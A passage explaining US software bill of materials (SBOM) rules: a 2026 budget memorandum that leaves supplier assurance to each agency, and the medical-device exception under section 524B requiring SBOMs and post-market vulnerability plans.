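In January 2026, the budget office withdrew that requirement in memorandum M-26-05. Each agency now decides what assurance it needs from its suppliers. It may still use the old attestation form and may write contracts that entitle it to an SBOM on request. A company that sells to several agencies may face different demands from each. These rules place no SBOM duty on companies that sell nothing to the government.

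Medical devices are the main exception. Since 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required companies that seek approval for a new internet-connected device to give the Food and Drug Administration a software bill of materials (SBOM) that includes its open-source components. They must also have a plan for finding and fixing flaws after the device is on sale. The agency's guidance, which isn't binding, goes further than the European minimum by asking manufacturers to state whether each component is actively maintained, no longer maintained or abandoned, and when support will end.
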